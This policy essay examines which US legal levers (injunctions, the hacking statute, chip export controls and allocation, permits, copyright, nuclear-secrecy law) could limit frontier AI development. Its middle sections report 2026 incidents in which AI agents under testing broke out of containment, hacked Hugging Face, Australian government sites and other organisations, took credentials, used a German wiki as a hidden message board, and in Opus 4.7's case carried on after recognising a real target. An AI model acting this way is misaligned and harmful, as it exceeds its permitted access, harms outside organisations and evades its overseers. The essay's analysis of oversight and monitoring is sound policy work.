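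In 2008, two men asked the same Hawaii court to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. They lost, and an appeals court held in 2010 that a speculative fear is not an injury. People who sue over AI have better evidence, because the physicists said the collider was safe, whereas Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, as Swenson (2026) recalls in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. But his estimate covers the whole future of AI, and a plaintiff has to show what a particular defendant's conduct will do.

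Courts do sometimes let people sue over small risks. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington let an environmental group challenge a rule on an ozone-depleting chemical that raised each person's lifetime risk of skin cancer by about 1 in 200,000. The group had nearly half a million members, so a few of them would probably fall ill. The release in the worked example would pose a smaller risk to each person. At $10 million per life, $10 trillion in harm is about a million deaths. Even if all the victims were American, a 1-in-10,000 chance of that harm would give the average American a risk of about 1 in 3.4 million. The plaintiff would also have to prove the 1-in-10,000 figure, which is much harder than estimating cancers from ultraviolet light.

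More recent cases support the same conclusion. In July 2026, for example, a federal court in California considered a privacy suit over Google's Gemini features. Inside Class Actions, a law firm's blog, concludes from the case that plaintiffs must allege what an AI tool actually did, not just what it could do.

A plaintiff with standing would still have to pass the test for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until trial. In federal court he must show that:

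- he is likely to win the case;
- he is likely to suffer harm that money can't repair;
- the balance of hardships favours him;
- the order would serve the public interest.

Death by engineered pathogen is harm that money can't repair, but the Supreme Court held in 2008 that a preliminary injunction requires more than a possibility of such harm. The developer would describe the patients and businesses that need its model, and might argue that publishing a model is protected speech. The court would also normally make the plaintiff post a bond to cover the developer's losses if the order proved wrong. For a frontier model, six months of lost sales could be worth billions. A judge can reduce the bond, but few private plaintiffs could afford even a small fraction of that amount.

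State courts are more promising, because the federal rules on standing don't bind them. The four nonprofits sued in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs seek an injunction but not damages. According to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), they want the judge to hold the five companies to the level their best systems had reached on November 12, 2026, and forbid them to develop or deploy anything more capable. The nonprofits would also bar AI systems from carrying out or running research into more capable AI on their own.

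This would be a capability limit in the full sense and would need no new statute, but a judge is very unlikely to grant it. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of real safety problems substantial but the case for this injunction much harder to make. The judge would have to decide what "more capable" means and supervise five companies' research, while developers outside the case carried on. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that no defendant had responded and no court had ruled by November 13. It also mentions a suit accusing several of the same companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

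Asking a court for an order may have some effect before any ruling. In September, Florida asked the judge in its own case to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI later said it had paused training its most capable models after the motion was filed and would not resume until it had more safeguards. The company had other reasons to pause, since its agents had recently broken into other organisations' systems, but the timing suggests the motion may have contributed.

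A victim of an earlier break-in, such as Hugging Face, would have a better chance with a smaller request, such as an order to contain agents. Repeated incidents would help it show that another is likely, and a judge can supervise such an order much more easily than a freeze on research. Nobody has yet suffered a comparable injury from a model that can help make a pathogen.

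## Whether any lever can limit training or use inside the company

A research model intended only for internal use carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Early accounts had mentioned a "pre-release" model, but OpenAI never planned to release this one, so a rule requiring tests before release would never have applied to it.

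An unreleased model can do harm in other ways too. It could sabotage the developer's systems, or a spy could copy its weights. If the Californian company decided not to sell its pathogen model but kept it on its servers, a thief could still take it, and officials would have no release to block.

Internal models may also have weaker safeguards than public ones. To measure what its models could do, OpenAI ran these tests without many of the protections it gives customers. It later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and setup could make its models over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure in the same kind of test.

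### What the agents did

In July, OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials and some private data. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, played a smaller part by copying private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with its public models. The agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the company did not connect its agents to the attack until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

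Other developers then checked their own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had reached the real systems of three organisations. Meta disclosed a break-in without naming the model. SiliconANGLE's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) identifies it as Muse Spark 1.1, based on press reports. Google confirmed three more, according to a news report quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). In September, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for a separate set of intrusions that had happened during training as well as testing.

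| Developer and date | Models | Released? | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | Not named | Not stated | Entered Australian government websites |
| OpenAI, July | Internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Only GPT-5.6 Sol | Broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems |
| Anthropic, from April | Opus 4.7 | Timing of test and release not stated | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's data |
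| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | To approved organisations in June. Timing of test not stated | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and took a security company's credentials |
| Anthropic | Internal research model | No | Broke into one company's application, then stopped |
| Meta, disclosed August | Muse Spark 1.1 | In July | Broke into an unnamed organisation |
| Google, May | Gemini, version not named | Not stated | Got into three companies' systems and stopped each time |

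Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was untrue because of a set-up mistake. That is a reasonable defence of the internal research model, which stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but a weaker one of Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company and carried on.

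Nearly all these break-ins happened during tests of hacking ability, the tests that most proposals would make compulsory. Requiring these tests could therefore cause more such accidents unless developers also had to contain the models they were testing.

### What officials did about it

Officials in Washington first responded by asking questions. The President's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, according to a Reuters story posted by the Office of Representative Ted Lieu. On July 31 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent a letter questioning Meta's safeguards for internal deployment and how the company decides to relax them during tests.

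In September, President Trump stood by light regulation, citing competition with China (Johnson 2026, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*). Three weeks later, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to adopt mandatory safety standards and independent testing, including tests of whether models escape their sandboxes (Johnson 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

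Officials also learned of some incidents late. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, published a notice on July 24 about the Hugging Face attack, apparently unaware that OpenAI's agents had entered Australian government sites the month before. One site was a portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurer, but the agents did not reach individual medical records. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the intrusions "obviously unacceptable" and said the government had heard of them almost three months afterwards. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI also did not disclose for weeks that agents had used a German wiki as a message board.

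Levers on internal use can't work unless officials know what is happening inside the company. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the White House's secret framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents caused by unreleased models, and state laws did not cover what happened at Hugging Face. In California, for instance, a developer generally has to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, although the law has a separate category for models that deceive their developers.

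Developers imposed the only known limits on training and testing that summer. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, the day it found the first suspicious records. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The company also put its largest planned run on hold. One reason was that its next model, Astra, might have reached the highest level of hacking risk in OpenAI's own framework.

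OpenAI presents the pause as its own decision. A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration that it would delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Fifteen state attorneys general had told OpenAI on August 3 to stop the tests that led to the hacking, so outside pressure may have contributed. But the company chose how long to wait, and it had released Astra by September 9. Companies can also weaken voluntary limits, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's means of controlling them.

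### The hacking statute

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, fits the July attack badly. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told a Senate hearing that reports of the attack "would read like a criminal indictment" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that a prosecutor has to prove the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone. Leonard Bailey, who used to run the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring the charge under the present law.

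Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, replies that only the first company to have such an accident can say it didn't know its models could do this. His argument gets stronger with each incident, but it proves only that a company knew of a risk, not that it knew about a particular break-in. A court would probably side with Bailey on the July attack. It might be less forgiving of a developer that repeated the test next year with the same faulty containment.

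If prosecutors did have a credible case, they could offer to drop it in return for changes inside the company, supervised by an outside monitor. They often settle corporate cases this way. But the changes would concern containment, because a developer that built a much more dangerous model and kept it securely contained would not be hacking anyone.

### Chip export controls

Commerce already uses export controls to limit training on a large scale, but only abroad. Since October 2022 it has required licences to send the most advanced AI chips to China, with the stated aim of limiting China's ability to develop advanced AI. Nvidia then modified its best chips to fall just under the limits. In October 2023 Commerce restricted the modified chips too, and skipped the usual 30-day wait before the rule took effect. LawAI quotes Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, promising that if companies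 redesigned a chip for AI again, she would control it "the very next day".

Commerce has since both loosened and tightened the policy. In January 2026 it began to consider exports of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but older chip, to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Its November 16 rule tightened control over remote access to chips abroad.

The research group Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. This is probably the best available number, but it does not show how much of the gap the controls caused. American developers also had more money and an earlier start, but the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The controls have therefore almost certainly slowed Chinese developers,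 though nobody has measured well by how much.

None of this lets Commerce impose a capability limit on an American developer at home. The Export Control Reform Act covers items that leave the country or pass to foreign persons, and a chip shipped from a warehouse in California to a data centre in Texas does neither. Commerce has more power over an American company that wants to build abroad, because sending the chips to many countries requires a licence, which can carry conditions. Commerce could, for example, forbid training above a certain size at a site in the Gulf, but the company could then do its largest runs in Texas.

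### Allocating chips at home

The Defense Production Act might let the President restrict access to chips domestically, as export controls do abroad. LawAI suggests that the government could allocate scarce chips only to companies that meet licensing requirements written by the Commerce Department. A milder version would make chipmakers fill government orders before private ones, which would delay a developer's training run as a side effect. No president has tried to limit AI development in either way.

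The legal ground is the allocation power in Title I. The President could make the required finding of scarcity more easily for chips than for models, since developers often wait months for chips. But if his real purpose is to stop a company from building a dangerous model, and the Pentagon already has all the chips it wants, he would struggle to show that defence needs require the order.

To work as a capability limit, an allocation order would also have to cover chips that developers already own, not only new ones. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips, each of which performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. A training run of 10^27 operations, ten times California's threshold, would take about 290 days. If the government took half the chips, the same run would take about 580 days and could produce the same model. To stop the run, the order would have to forbid it or claim most of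 the chips for some other use. On paper, such an order is the closest thing to a domestic capability limit in existing federal law, so it would be among the levers most exposed to challenge under the major questions doctrine.

### Permits for data centres and power

An AI developer needs a large building and a great deal of electricity to train a frontier model, and local officials can refuse or delay both. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, rejected a large data-centre project after residents objected to its use of water and power. The project's developer continued with it outside the city limits. In Memphis, xAI began running gas turbines for its data centre before it had air permits, and the county's health department approved 15 turbines in July 2025.

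These officials were applying laws about land use and pollution. If a county refused a permit because it feared what a model might do, its reason would fall outside its zoning and air-quality rules, and the company would have a good chance of getting the refusal overturned. A county also can't tell what a building will be used for, since the same chips can train models and answer customers' questions. Permits can delay a domestic developer's next model by months, but they can't limit its capability.

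The federal government has more freedom as a landlord. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal sites for AI data centres and to require developers to assess the national security implications of models they trained there. The order placed a condition on training without a new statute. President Trump revoked it that July. A later president could restore the condition or add a size limit to the lease, though developers could avoid either by building on private land.

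### Destroying models under copyright law

Copyright law is unusual among these levers because it can apply to a model that nobody outside the company has used. Copying a book without permission can infringe copyright even if the copy never leaves the company. A court can order a company to destroy infringing copies and the materials used to reproduce them. In its 2023 suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the New York Times asked for the destruction of every GPT model that incorporated its articles.

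That remedy covers a model only if the model is itself a copy or a means of making copies. LawAI notes the newspaper's claim that GPT-4 had memorised long passages and could reproduce them. European courts have disagreed about whether models contain copies, under their own laws. In November 2025 London's High Court held that an image model was not an infringing copy because it did not store its training pictures. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised.

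Courts and plaintiffs have targeted datasets more readily than models. When Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, it also agreed to destroy the pirated files but kept its models. The judge had already held that training on books could be fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not.

In the worst case LawAI considers for developers, which it rates as unlikely, a court forbids them to train on any copyrighted work without permission and awards up to $150,000 for each work infringed. For a dataset of 100,000 books, that could reach $15 billion. LawAI thinks this could briefly halt large training runs in the United States, and that Congress would then step in to help the developers, perhaps imposing a licensing requirement in return.

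Even a halt like that would not limit capability. A developer that bought licences for its data could train a model of any size, while one that trained a small, harmless model on stolen novels would have to scrap it. Copyright might delay the next dangerous model and make it more expensive, but copyright law gives a judge no grounds to consider whether the model is dangerous.

### Nuclear secrets

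The Atomic Energy Act does name a catastrophic hazard, atomic weapons. It restricts all data on their design, manufacture or use, even data that a private person worked out without seeing a government document. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author had no access to classified information. The government dropped the case months later, after a newspaper had published similar material.

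LawAI applies this to models, since a capable enough model might produce restricted data by drawing inferences from public sources. The Energy Department could issue a regulation declaring that models that fail certain safety criteria are likely to produce such data, and use its existing rules to require a permit for them. The Attorney General can also ask a court to prevent a violation. The Act restricts who may receive restricted data, so it could arguably apply inside the company when an engineer without security clearance reads the model's output.

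This would be a capability limit in a sense, and it could bind a domestic developer before release, but it would be very narrow. The developer could comply by removing the model's knowledge of weapon design or filtering its answers, and still make the model better at biology and hacking. LawAI expects a First Amendment challenge and doubts that the government could easily show in advance that a developer had reason to believe its model would be used to harm the United States. It considers a licensing regime on this basis somewhat unlikely.

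The Act could also discourage testing. A company that tests whether its model can design a nuclear bomb may end up holding a document it has no right to possess. This is one reason for the government to run these tests itself, in classified settings.

### Whether less computing power means less capability

People who favour these levers can answer that a lever's stated purpose doesn't matter. Training a model with less computing power makes it less capable, whether the chip shortage came from an export rule, a priority order or a dispute over groundwater. This argument is correct but incomplete. Bigger training runs have produced better models fairly reliably for years, and a developer with no electricity can't train anything.

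How long such a limit would last depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. In a well-known example that year, DeepSeek trained a model close to the American frontier on about 2,000 of the modified Nvidia chips that Commerce had restricted the year before.

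Suppose a dangerous ability appears at ten times the effective computing power (computing power adjusted for efficiency) of today's largest training run. If training runs grow fourfold a year, roughly the recent trend, and efficiency doubles every eight months, developers will reach that point in about 11 months. If the government freezes the size of runs today, efficiency gains alone will get them there in about 27 months. The freeze delays this by about 16 months, which is a lot of time to improve safeguards or pass a law.

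But if AI systems speed up research so that efficiency doubles every four months, developers arrive in 8 months without the freeze and 13 with it, so the gain shrinks to 5 months. A fixed limit therefore helps least when progress is fastest, and it would have to come down every year to keep the same effect.

Efficiency gains depend partly on computing power, which helps the case for a limit. Researchers need chips to try out new methods. Gundlach and colleagues also found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that most of the measured gains depend on scale and are much smaller in small runs. A freeze would probably slow the gains too, so the 27 months may be an underestimate.

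The Hugging Face attack is harder to fit into this argument. OpenAI describes the internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which officials had cleared for broad release on about the day the agents began their escape. Any size limit that allowed the released model would have allowed the internal one too. OpenAI also traces the attack largely to agents that did an enormous amount of reasoning on each task and pooled their work across tests. A limit on training would not have counted the computing power they used. Better monitoring would have been more useful. According to OpenAI, its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, using roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. None of the levers on chips, permits or copyright gives officials grounds to require such monitoring.
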